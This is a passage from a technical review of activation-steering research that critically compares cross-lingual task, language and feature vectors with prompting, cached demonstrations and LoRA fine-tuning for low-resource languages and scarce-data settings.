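Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, measured performance on the task itself. The model reads a sentence and names the emotions in it, such as fear or anger. The score is macro-F1. For each emotion, precision P is the share of the model's labels that are right, recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds, and

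F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the emotions. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The "other languages" columns are averages over the four other languages.

| Language of the sentence | No vector | Vector, same language | Vector, other languages | Five demonstrations, same language | Five demonstrations, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 66.6 | 56.4 |
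| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 64.1 | 47.2 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 71.3 |

A vector from another language did almost as well as one from the same language, and sometimes slightly better. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Russian vector raised the English score from 36.1% to 43.0%, while the English vector raised it to 39.6%. Demonstrations in the same language were usually much better than either kind of vector, but demonstrations in another language were only a little better.

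The scoring puts the vectors at a disadvantage. For prompts without demonstrations, the researchers counted only the first token the model wrote, so a sentence with two emotions could get at most one correct label. With demonstrations, the model could write ten tokens. The first-token rule may also have lowered the scores without a vector, because a model that begins its answer with "The" gets no credit. Some of the vectors' gain could therefore come from the format of the answer.

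A second experiment used a deliberately confusing prompt that left out the instruction and listed colours and countries alongside the emotions. Without a vector, Qwen scored 0.6% in English and 0% in Chinese. It answered "yellow" to a sentence about fear, an understandable error since the prompt didn't name the task. The Spanish vector raised the English score to 50.2%. As with the bare prompt "Corn →", the common part g alone can't explain this. The vector must have carried information about the task that worked across languages.

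Xue and colleagues also compared the vectors directly and found cosine similarities between languages of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. But high similarities would be expected, because the instructions and labels were always in English, every prompt ended in the same way, and the researchers subtracted nothing from the vectors. The English labels also make transfer easier, since the model always answers in the same language.

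The choice of attention heads is somewhat relevant to transfer between tasks. The researchers picked the heads using an unrelated task, choosing a word from a list, then averaged those heads' outputs over emotion prompts to get the vector. The heads were useful for both tasks, but the vector came from the emotion task. To test whether the two tasks' vectors share a component, the researchers could have added the vector from the word-choosing task to the emotion prompts.

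Adding the emotion vectors to prompts that already had demonstrations raised the score in 21 of the 25 language pairs, and the average gain over all 25 was 2.6 points. None of the five languages tested is low-resource. The dataset covers 28 languages, and a test on the smaller ones would be more useful to someone who lacks labelled data.

### A vector for a language

In multilingual in-context learning, the demonstrations are often in English, where data is plentiful, while the question is in another language. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tried to reduce this mismatch with a vector that moves the model's hidden states from English towards the other language.

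To compute the vector, they join six solved problems into one text and make a parallel version in the target language. They run the model on both versions and average the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens. If h̄_ℓ(i) is this average for text i in language ℓ, the language vector is

v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [h̄_ℓ(i) − h̄_English(i)]

On school mathematics problems, vectors averaged over tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%, while vectors from the last token alone lowered it to 59.9%.

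For each language, they used a validation set to choose among up to 96 combinations of layer, strength and part of the prompt to change. The three tasks were school mathematics problems (MGSM), simpler arithmetic problems (MSVAMP), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI). Together these cover 19 languages. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | English demonstrations | With language vector | Demonstrations in several languages | Target-language demonstrations |
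|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 65.9 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| MGSM, Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| XNLI, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| MSVAMP, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| MSVAMP, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 77.7 |
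| MSVAMP, Qwen2.5-14B | 82.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 83.0 |

The vector raised the average every time, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The gains for single languages are much less certain, because MGSM has only 84 test questions per language, so each question is worth 1.2 points. But when the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with different random seeds, the mean score rose in all 12 MGSM languages, by 5.3 points on average.

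Kirtane and Huang classify five of the MGSM languages as low-resource. The next table gives Llama's accuracy on them, first with the best settings for each language and then with one setting for all languages.

| Language | English demonstrations | Vector, own settings | Vector, shared settings | Target-language demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 32.1 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 52.4 |
| Bengali | 57.1 | 61.9 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
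| Swahili | 56.0 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.7 |
| Catalan | 64.3 | 69.0 | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Galician | 64.3 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 77.4 |
| All 12 languages | 61.0 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 68.2 |

When all 12 languages shared the same settings, their average gain fell from 4.9 points to 2.0. Swahili and Galician kept their whole gain, but Basque gained nothing and Bengali lost 3.6 points. Choosing settings for each language requires labelled questions in that language, and computing the vector requires parallel questions. Catalan and Galician are also less typical of low-resource languages because they closely resemble Spanish and Portuguese. For Basque, which has no known relatives, demonstrations in Basque worked far better than the vector.

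A comparison with random vectors suggests that some of the gain comes from tuning. On XNLI, random vectors with settings chosen in the same way raised Llama's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about two thirds of the gain from the language vector. The share was about the same in the smaller Qwen model and one third in the larger one. With up to 96 settings to choose from, even a random vector is likely to have one that works fairly well.

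### Does a language vector work on other tasks?

If the vector represents only the language, it should work equally well whichever task it comes from. Kirtane and Huang tested all six transfers between their three tasks on Qwen2.5-7B. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted five as successful and concluded that the vectors generally capture language rather than task.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Vectors from XNLI raised accuracy on MGSM by 2.7 points, but no other transfer gained as much as one point. Vectors from MGSM left average accuracy on MSVAMP unchanged. Vectors from XNLI lowered accuracy on MSVAMP from 76.0% to 75.8% when both averages cover the same seven languages. The apparent gain of 0.6 points arises because the paper compared an average over seven languages with a baseline over nine. Vectors from MSVAMP lowered XNLI accuracy from 75.2% to 48.0%, and in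 Thai to 29.0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this failure to mathematical patterns in the vectors, but vectors from MGSM, which is also a mathematics dataset, caused no such drop.

Vectors can also be built from ordinary parallel sentences, which contain no task. In Llama, these vectors raised average accuracy by 1.0 point on MGSM and 0.7 on MSVAMP, but lowered it by 2.5 points on XNLI. Vectors built from the tasks' own examples raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.9 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the kind of text used to build the vector, not only on its language.

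The latest version, from October 2026, supports a narrower claim than the earlier one. In its transfer results, only one direction gains more than a point, and two fall below the baseline. It adds the test with shared settings, and another in which both the vectors and the validation questions come from a different mathematics dataset. In that second test, Llama's average on the nine languages the datasets share rose from 63.5% to 65.9%, compared with 67.9% when everything came from MGSM. The latest version also treats the scores with target-language demonstrations as a reference, whereas the earlier one called them an upper bound even though the language vector sometimes scored higher.

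Some evidence suggests that the vectors reflect real similarities between languages. The closest pairs were Catalan and Galician, and Hindi and Urdu, each with a cosine of about 0.96. Hindi and Urdu sound much alike but use different scripts, so the vectors can't represent only the script. However, every vector is computed by subtracting the same English hidden states, which alone could give two unrelated languages a cosine of about 0.5. The earlier version also used different datasets for different languages. The closest pairs stayed the same when the researchers recomputed all the vectors from one collection of parallel sentences, but the researchers acknowledge that the broader groups in the earlier version partly reflected the datasets.

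### The mean of the other languages' vectors

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, 2026) came closest to separating a common part from a specific part. They made vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Each vector is the average hidden state for figurative sentences minus the average for literal image captions in the same language, scaled to length one. These vectors are not activation shifts, because the prompts contain no demonstrations, but the researchers' test would work just as well on shifts.

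The model had to continue a literal caption, without any instruction about style. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. Over 408 combinations of model, category and pair of languages, a vector from another language raised the average share of continuations that did from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

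For each language, the researchers then averaged the vectors of the other languages and rescaled the result to length one. Call this vector o, and the language's own vector v. The residual is what remains of v after removing the part along o:

r = v − (v · o) o

They rescaled r to length one as well. For example, if v is (0.8, 0.6) and o is (1, 0), r is (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1). The rescaling favours the residual, because adding the rescaled r adds more of that part of v than adding v does. The table shows the percentage of outputs with the intended figure of speech, averaged over four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

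| Language | No vector | Own vector | Mean of other languages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 13.8 |
| Spanish | 9.9 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 8.1 |
| German | 12.5 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 15.7 |
| Chinese | 14.9 | 23.8 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| Italian | 12.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Bengali | 3.0 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

In English, Spanish and German, the mean of the other languages beat the language's own vector, and the residual did little or nothing. Averaging probably helps by reducing peculiarities of each language's dataset. In Chinese and Italian, the residual kept most of the effect, so those languages' own vectors must contain something useful that the mean lacks. Across the 24 combinations of model and language, the mean matched or beat the language's own vector in 15, and the residual did worse than that vector in all 24.

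Bengali is the only low-resource language of the six, and the mean vector of the other languages helped it least. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors were the best source for the other languages, with an average gain of 18.9 points. Vectors from the other languages, however, lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.6 points. A likely reason is that the model can't write figurative Bengali well. Even when the prompt asked for a particular figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it only 20.8% of the time in Bengali, compared with 45% to 66% in the other languages. The language model used as judge was also less accurate in Bengali.

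Another control tests more directly whether different tasks share a common part. For English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues averaged only vectors that differed from the test in both language and category, so the test on metaphor, for example, used no metaphor vectors. This mean raised the average rate from 16.1% to 22.8%, while the mean for the matching category raised it to 25.3%. About 73% of the gain therefore did not depend on the category. In Llama and Ministral, the two means did about equally well.

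The analogous vector for in-context learning would be the mean shift of all tasks except the target. But metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm are far more alike than translation and arithmetic. All four vectors also come from contrasts with image captions, so they could share a shift away from the plain style of captions. The researchers partly checked this using 50 metaphorical sentences, each paired with a literal sentence of the same meaning. Vectors from these pairs still worked in English and Chinese, but the check covered only metaphor.

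The vectors also made the text less coherent. When the vector came from another language, the share of Qwen3-8B outputs that were mostly or completely incoherent rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. The share that were both figurative and reasonably coherent also rose, from 8.5% to 17.9%.

### Features of successful reasoning

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model fails at mathematics in some languages because it doesn't use abilities it uses in English. They looked for those abilities with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 entries, called features.

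They start with problems that the model solves in English but not in another language, such as Thai. They record the most active feature at every token of both solutions. They keep the features that appear in at least one correct English solution and in none of the failed Thai ones, then rank them by how many English solutions contain them. They discard the rarest tenth and the most common half, which tend to reflect general writing habits.

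For each remaining feature f, the weight w_f is its average activation in correct English solutions minus its average in correct Thai ones. If u_f is the feature's vector in the dictionary, the method adds

Δh = α Σ w_f u_f

to the hidden state at layer 20 for every token the model writes. The selection is elaborate, but it produces a single fixed vector. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with this vector, on competition mathematics (MATH500) and school mathematics (MGSM). English scores are given for comparison.

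| Language | Gemma, MATH500 | Gemma, MGSM | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 48.2 / 49.2 | 78.4 / 82.4 | 60.8 / 63.7 | 80.4 / 82.0 |
| Korean | 49.2 / 52.4 | 76.4 / 78.4 | 65.0 / 66.6 | 79.6 / 80.0 |
| Vietnamese | 48.2 / 51.8 | – | 63.7 / 66.6 | – |
| Swahili | – | 75.6 / 79.2 | – | 15.2 / 19.6 |
| English | 56.9 | 89.6 | 73.6 | 95.2 |

The researchers also tested psychology questions, and repeated everything with Spanish in place of English. Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations, by 2.2 points on average. Many of the individual gains are smaller than one standard error (about 2.6 points for Gemma on MGSM). The MGSM scores are all multiples of 0.4, so the test must have used all 250 questions, apparently including those that helped to choose the features. This would make the gains look larger than they would be on new problems.

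The control results on Gemma and MATH500 are mixed. Adding an equal number of random features lowered accuracy in Thai and Korean, as expected if the choice of features matters. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones (52.3% against 51.8%). A test in English gives clearer evidence that the model seems to use the selected features when it solves problems in that language. Suppressing the features selected for Thai, Korean and Vietnamese lowered English accuracy by 2.9, 6.8 and 4.8 points, respectively, while suppressing random features lowered it by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

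Of the four target languages, only Swahili is clearly low-resource. Song and colleagues call all four low-resource because together they make up less than 4% of a large collection of training text. But Korean and Vietnamese have far more text and labelled data than most of the world's languages, and Kirtane and Huang class Thai as medium-resource. Without the vector, Gemma solved 75.6% of the Swahili problems and Qwen only 15.2%. Adding the vector closed about a quarter of the gap to English for Gemma, but only about 6% for Qwen. Qwen probably struggles mostly with Swahili itself, and a vector of reasoning features from English can't supply knowledge of the language.

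## Whether a shift can replace prompting or fine-tuning when data is scarce

An activation shift from another task or language is useful only if it works better than the other options available when data is scarce. Suppose a housing association has 20 labelled repair requests and wants a model to sort requests into seven categories. It could describe the categories in a zero-shot prompt, add some of the 20 requests to the prompt as demonstrations, or fine-tune the model on all 20. It could also borrow demonstrations from another task, such as sorting news stories, or record an activation shift on that task and add it to the model's activations.

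Fine-tuning need not change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common light method, keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

The options have different requirements:

| Option | Labelled data | Access to the model | What to tune | Extra cost per query |
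|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Text only | Wording | None |
| Target-task demonstrations | About 1 to 15 target examples | Text only | Choice and order of examples | Longer prompt |
| Demonstrations from another task | Source examples | Text only | Source task and example | Slightly longer prompt |
| Shift from another task | Source examples, and usually some target examples for tuning | Hidden states | Layer and strength | Almost none |
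| LoRA | Tens to thousands of target examples | Weights | Rank, learning rate, when to stop | None once BA is merged into W |

### What demonstrations cost

Xiong and colleagues measured how many GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) Llama3.1-8B needs to answer 64 school arithmetic questions, assuming 128-token answers. They compared demonstrations with a task operator, which reproduces the stored effect of demonstrations in every attention head.

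| Method | Prompt tokens | GFLOPs per query | Memory for stored results (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69 | 3,180 | 25 |
| Eight demonstrations | 1,602 | 29,350 | 216 |
| Eight demonstrations, cached | 1,602 | 3,340 | 216 |
| Task operator | 69 | 3,180 | 25 |

The operator cuts computation by about 90% if the model reprocesses the demonstrations for every query. But if the model stores and reuses (caches) its results for the demonstrations, the operator saves only 160 GFLOPs per query, or about 5%.

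Caching also changes how many queries it takes for the operator to offset the compute used to extract it. Extraction takes 32 runs with demonstrations, or about 939,000 GFLOPs. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the operator offsets this after about 36 queries, compared with uncached prompting. By the same arithmetic, it takes about 5,900 queries compared with cached prompting, or about 670 if the extraction uses the cache too.

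The main remaining benefit is lower memory use, 25 MB instead of 216 MB. Queries for the same task can share one stored copy of the demonstrations, so this matters most for a service that handles many tasks at once.

Replacing demonstrations with a shift saves more time and memory when the demonstrations contain images. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) timed a model that answers questions about pictures. It took 98 milliseconds to begin its answer without demonstrations and 1,430 milliseconds with eight, while total memory rose from 16.5 to 29.8 GiB. They processed the demonstrations again for every query, so caching would have removed much of the delay but not the extra memory.

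A stored effect can also draw on more demonstrations than a prompt can comfortably hold. On the task of removing repeated letters, Xiong and colleagues raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.1% to 46.1% by averaging operators from eight batches of eight demonstrations, but all 64 demonstrations came from the target task. The operators transferred from school arithmetic did worse than eight target demonstrations in six of eight cases, so with eight labelled examples it is usually better to try them in the prompt first.

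### Demonstrations from another task

Chatterjee and colleagues introduced cross-task prompting for cases with no labelled examples of the target task. The prompt contains a definition of the source task, one solved example of it, a definition of the target task and the new question. Averaged over ten source and five target tasks, accuracy was 107% higher than with the zero-shot prompt in LLaMA-2 7B, 18.6% higher in LLaMA-2 13B and 3.2% higher in GPT-3.5.

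The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because the starting accuracy was so low. Average accuracy rose from 18.4% to about 38%, and the zero-shot scores included 4.6% on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. The smallest model must often have failed to answer with a letter, so one example of any multiple-choice task could help a great deal. GPT-3.5 rose only from 69.8% to about 72%. The method also added little for the newer Llama model that Tang and colleagues used.

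Accuracy also depends on which source example is chosen. Chatterjee and colleagues searched 10,000 examples of each source task for the one most similar to the question. When they chose examples at random for LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy fell to zero in 7 of 25 task pairs. Adding more source examples did not help, and sometimes hurt.

A better method was to use the source tasks to label target examples. The researchers took eight unlabelled target questions, had the model answer each one with the help of every source task in turn, and kept the most common answer as the label. They then used the eight labelled questions as ordinary demonstrations. In LLaMA-2 13B, average accuracy was 62.2% with these labels, 62.1% with correct labels and 40.6% with labels from zero-shot prompts. In the 7B model, the figures were 48.5%, 47.6% and 26.9%.

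This method needs only unlabelled questions, which are often easy to find, and it works on models that return only text. That makes it a serious alternative to a shared shift, but Tang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### Vectors compared with prompts

Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria, including reliability and the need for data. They count low data and computing needs as strengths of difference-based steering, the family that includes activation shifts, but find the evidence on its generalization mixed. The ratings, which they call "indicative rather than definitive", leave out differences in accuracy. They point out that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with each other or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning.

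In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked when a vector can have the same effect as added prompt text. They analysed one attention head at one layer, holding all the other hidden states fixed. If the head's weights meet a certain condition, adding the right vector to the last input token exactly reproduces the effect of one extra prompt token.

The vector depends on the head's query vector q, so it may fail when q changes. Zhu and Zhu show that it still works for another query vector q′ if

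(q′ − q) · u = 0 for every u in a certain set of directions U

For one prompt token, U has at most two dimensions, so in a head with 128 dimensions the match still holds under most kinds of change in q. Each additional prompt token can add a dimension to U. A 130-token prompt could fill the whole space, and the condition would then no longer guarantee a match for any other query vector. The eight arithmetic demonstrations in the cost comparison used about 1,530 tokens. A fixed vector may still be a good approximation, but the analysis suggests that it can replace a short instruction more easily than a long set of demonstrations.

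Zhu and Zhu compared steering with written instructions in four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. The five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, control sentiment, control politeness, and give the final answer to a mathematics problem either inside a box or in plain text. Instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering worked better for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to box them fits this tendency, while an instruction to use plain text has to overcome it.

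A vector may therefore be useful when a model understands an instruction but doesn't follow it. But these vectors came from examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour, not from demonstrations of another task.

Ding and colleagues compared vectors, demonstrations and LoRA on the 18 simple text tasks that Hendel and colleagues had used. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

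| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 12.5 |
| One demonstration | 64.3 |
| Five demonstrations | 86.8 |
| Fifteen demonstrations | 90.8 |
| Function vector | 48.2 |
| Task vector | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 77.7 |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5 |

The function vectors and task vectors came from the target tasks, yet both did worse than prompting with five demonstrations. A shift from another task would be unlikely to work here, because the prompts don't state the task.

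The last row is Ding and colleagues' own method. It adds one trained vector to the input embeddings of the final token and the words that introduce the answer, and another to the embeddings of the rest of the prompt. It was slightly more accurate than prompting with fifteen demonstrations and uses no more compute per query than a zero-shot prompt. But training the vectors required up to 256 labelled examples per task, another 64 for development, and access to the model's weights. In these respects, the method is closer to LoRA than to a recorded shift.

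In an image model, the correct answer's first token often ranked first among the task's possible answers even before the vectors were added, but the model almost never wrote that answer. The vectors seem mainly to bring out answers the model already has, which is also the most promising explanation of how a common shift could help.

### LoRA with few examples

LoRA's result in the table is surprisingly poor, since five demonstrations beat training on up to 256 examples, possibly because the training was unstable. The standard deviation of LoRA's accuracy between runs was 2.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5 for five demonstrations. Settings better suited to these small tasks might have narrowed the gap.

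With more data, LoRA overtook prompting. In Ding and colleagues' experiments on image questions, LoRA trained on 1,000 examples beat the best few-shot prompt by about 2 to 6 points on two datasets in two models. This comparison favours the trained methods somewhat, because the researchers used the same questions to pick each method's best round of training and to calculate its final score.

*Don't Lose Focus* compares steering with LoRA at equal numbers of examples, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Steering beat LoRA at every number of examples. LoRA also lost more general ability as the number grew, while the paper's own steering method stayed close to the original model. This is good evidence for steering when the aim is to change a general tendency, but the vector came from examples of that tendency, and the researchers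 chose its settings on a validation set.

Plain LoRA also does poorly on a more typical classification task. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) reports that, with 64 labelled news stories, it brought BERT-base, a small and much older language model, to about 68% of the accuracy possible with all the data. A modified version that starts from the main directions of the model's activations on the training examples reached about 89%.

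*IA2* (2025) also uses activations to improve fine-tuning. It first trains a LoRA adapter so that the model's activations without demonstrations resemble its activations with them, then trains on the correct answers. This worked better than training on the answers alone. The shift that demonstrations cause may therefore be more useful for guiding fine-tuning than for replacing it, at least when the user has some target examples and can train the model.

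### The hidden need for labels

Even a shift taken from another task usually requires some labelled target data, because researchers choose its layer and strength by trying several settings on labelled validation questions. In the experiments of *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the steering methods use one dataset to compute the vector and another to tune its strength, while LoRA uses only the second. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes its method as effective with little data because 300 to 500 pairs of contrasting examples work about as well as 1,000, but many people with scarce data have fewer than 300 examples.

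A small validation set may be too noisy to help. Suppose that moving the vector from one layer to another changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of the questions. With 50 validation questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

√(0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. CAST's average gains were about this size, so 50 questions could easily point to the wrong layer. The same 50 labelled questions would also supply more than enough demonstrations for a few-shot prompt.

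Strengths do not carry over well between models either. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested strengths of 1 to 4 in Llama models and 25 to 100 in Gemma models. At the higher strengths, the Llama models often produced repetitive or empty output, while the Gemma models remained stable even at 100. Ostermann and colleagues say that steering still lacks, among other tools, tested recipes for choosing layers.

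Xiong and colleagues chose layers for task vectors without using validation labels. They ran the model on 32 unlabelled questions with eight demonstrations in the prompt and recorded its answers. They then chose the layer at which the vector, without the demonstrations, made those answers most probable. This method still requires eight labelled examples of the target task. Someone who has none could hold back one of the source tasks and choose the settings that work best on it, but those settings may not suit the target.

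Access to the model's hidden states is a stricter requirement. A company that offers its model only as a service normally accepts and returns only text, so its customers can't apply a shift. They can still use any kind of prompt, and Chatterjee and colleagues tested their prompts on GPT-3.5 this way. The company can also offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights.

### Languages that the model barely knows

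Most experiments on data scarcity simulate it by withholding available data. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning!*, instead tested 20 languages that current models handle badly. Five use rare scripts, such as N'Ko in West Africa. The task was to sort sentences into seven topics, and always choosing the most common topic would give 25% accuracy.

They compared a zero-shot prompt with three kinds of help. The first was a few labelled demonstrations in the target language. The second was a similar sentence in that language with its English translation but no topic label. The third was IA3, a light fine-tuning method that multiplies some of the model's activations by learned numbers. IA3 used 701 labelled sentences and worked better than LoRA in their early tests. The table shows percent accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

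| Language | Zero-shot | Labelled demonstrations | Translated sentence | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N'Ko | 13.7 | 45.1 | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| Santali | 17.2 | 35.8 | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Tamasheq | 11.8 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Tigrinya | 18.6 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| Dzongkha | 12.8 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 49.5 |
| Wolof | 38.7 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 65.7 |
| Basque | 49.0 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 75.0 |

(The researchers also tested a Llama and a Gemma model, but the published scores for translated sentences are identical for these two in all 20 languages, so at least one set must be a mistake.)

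Fine-tuning worked best for Wolof and Basque, which use the Latin alphabet, but barely helped with Santali. This is partly because the tokenizer splits Santali text into 0.99 tokens per byte, so almost no token covers a whole letter. The model had also learned little Santali before fine-tuning. As a result, it soon overfitted the 701 examples, learning their peculiarities instead of a general rule.

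Using a translated sentence as an alternative requires more data than appears in the prompt, because the researchers searched all 701 sentences for the one most similar to each question. With randomly chosen sentences, DeepSeek scored 14.7% in Santali and 13.2% in N'Ko, no better than zero-shot. A similar sentence is likely to be about the same subject as the question, so its English translation can reveal the topic without teaching the model much of the language. The labelled demonstrations came from the same search, so they also relied on a much larger pool than the few in the prompt.

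Translated passages helped much less with reading comprehension, which is harder to solve through such hints. In Tigrinya, the Llama model answered only five more of 207 questions correctly with them. Fine-tuning did best in nine of the eleven languages tested.

Li, Zhao and Scarton did not test activation shifts, but a shift would have little existing ability to build on in Santali, which the model barely understands. A shift would have more to build on in Wolof, but fine-tuning also has more to build on there.

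Cegin and colleagues used steering to produce training data for small classifiers. They asked a large model to write labelled sentences in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese as well as languages with more data, such as German. As it wrote, they steered it with either a language vector or a "quality" vector, which was the difference between hidden states for human-written text and for the same text after machine translation into another language and back. They then trained a classifier on the sentences, 50 per label for sentiment and 20 per label for topics, and tested it on human-written text.

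Averaged over the languages, steering raised the classifiers' F1 scores by 1.7 to 4.6 points compared with zero-shot writing prompts, depending on the model, layer and vector. The gain was 0.7 to 3.0 points compared with writing prompts that contained examples in the target language. The largest gains over a zero-shot prompt were 13.6 points in Slovak and 13.1 in Amharic. Compared with prompts that contained examples, the gains in those languages were only 4.4 and 2.4 points with the same models, layers and kind of vector.

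Some of these gains may come from selection, because the researchers used validation data to choose the best of four steering strengths for each language, task and layer, while the unsteered prompts had no such setting to tune. Still, this is a sensible use of steering when data is scarce. The large model needs to run with the vector only once, to write the training data, and people can check the sentences before training a classifier on them.

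### Which option suits which case

A zero-shot prompt is the natural starting point, and it is often enough if the model works well in the language and the user can describe the task clearly. The prompt should list the allowed answers and state the required format, since much of the benefit of other methods can come from supplying this information.

A user with about five to fifteen labelled examples should normally put them in the prompt and cache them. This needs no access to the model's internals and adds little computation per query. If the user has only unlabelled examples, it is reasonable to label them with the help of other tasks, especially with a small model that does badly zero-shot. With a strong model, the gain will probably be small.

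Fine-tuning becomes more attractive with several hundred labelled examples, if the user can train the model and it already knows some of the language. If the model barely knows the language, people who can translate may be more useful than people who can label examples, as Li, Zhao and Scarton advise.

Adding a shift from another task makes sense in a narrower set of cases. It suits a user who has an open model, plenty of source data, and at most a handful of target examples. The model should be capable of the task but perform below its ability when given only an instruction. The case is stronger for a service that runs many tasks at once, where cached demonstrations would fill the memory, or for a model that fails to follow part of its instructions. Even then, the user needs enough labelled target questions to check that the shift helps more than it harms, and should first test whether those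 questions work better as demonstrations.
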